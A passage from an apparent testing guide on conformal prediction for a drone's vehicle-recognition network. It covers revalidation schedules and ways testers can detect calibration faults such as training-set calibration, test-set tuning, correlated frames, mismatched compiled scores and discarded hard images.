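Rerunning the stored images takes seconds, so a programme should do it after any software update. Revalidating for a new camera or theatre is far more expensive because new images must be labelled, and the programme should budget for that before it moves the drone. Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation at intervals as well as after particular events. Regular checks matter because some changes, such as the slow degradation of a sensor, have no obvious starting date.

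A device may switch between settings in flight when its software cannot tell which one is active. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that using the most cautious of the separate thresholds preserves coverage in every setting but makes the prediction sets larger. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should also support a return to earlier versions when problems appear. The programme should store each version's thresholds with its weights, since using old weights with new thresholds would create another mismatch.

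### How common faults appear in test data

Some developers calibrate on the network's training images, although standard conformal prediction requires separate ones, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes. The true labels of training images get unusually high scores, which might raise the drone's threshold from 0.30 to 0.80. On new images, many true labels then score below the threshold, and the prediction sets are often empty. With a sound threshold and a 90% target, a test on 300 images should produce about 30 misses, give or take 12. A count of 75 misses, along with much higher true-label scores in the calibration set than in the test set, points to this fault.

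Thresholds tuned on the test set produce results that are too good. Without such tuning, coverage varies from one test to the next. A method calibrated for 90% coverage has about a 7% chance of getting exactly 270 of 300 prediction sets correct, so three separately calibrated versions would all score exactly 90.0% only about three times in 10,000. The tester can check for tuning with a new set of images, on which tuned thresholds usually do worse.

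Repeated frames of the same vehicle make a small test look large. Suppose a supplier reports no misses in 300 images and claims a miss rate below 1%, but the images show only ten vehicles. If frames of the same vehicle nearly always give the same result, the test amounts to about ten independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. If a test does contain misses, a sign of this problem is that they cluster in the frames of one vehicle. The supplier should therefore provide vehicle identities and recording times with the test images.

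Testers may also receive scores from the original network instead of the compiled one. *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks* (2023) points out that rounding errors can change both the top label and its confidence. Running 20 of the supplier's images on the device and comparing the scores takes less than a second on the drone. If the scores differ by more than the system's deliberate randomness can explain, the supplier's results came from a different system.

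The removal of difficult images is a harder fault to spot. Labellers may discard blurred crops because they cannot identify the vehicle, so the test contains only clear ones and coverage looks high. The tester cannot detect this from the saved scores, and needs the number of crops the camera recorded, the number that reached the test, and the reason each of the others was left out.
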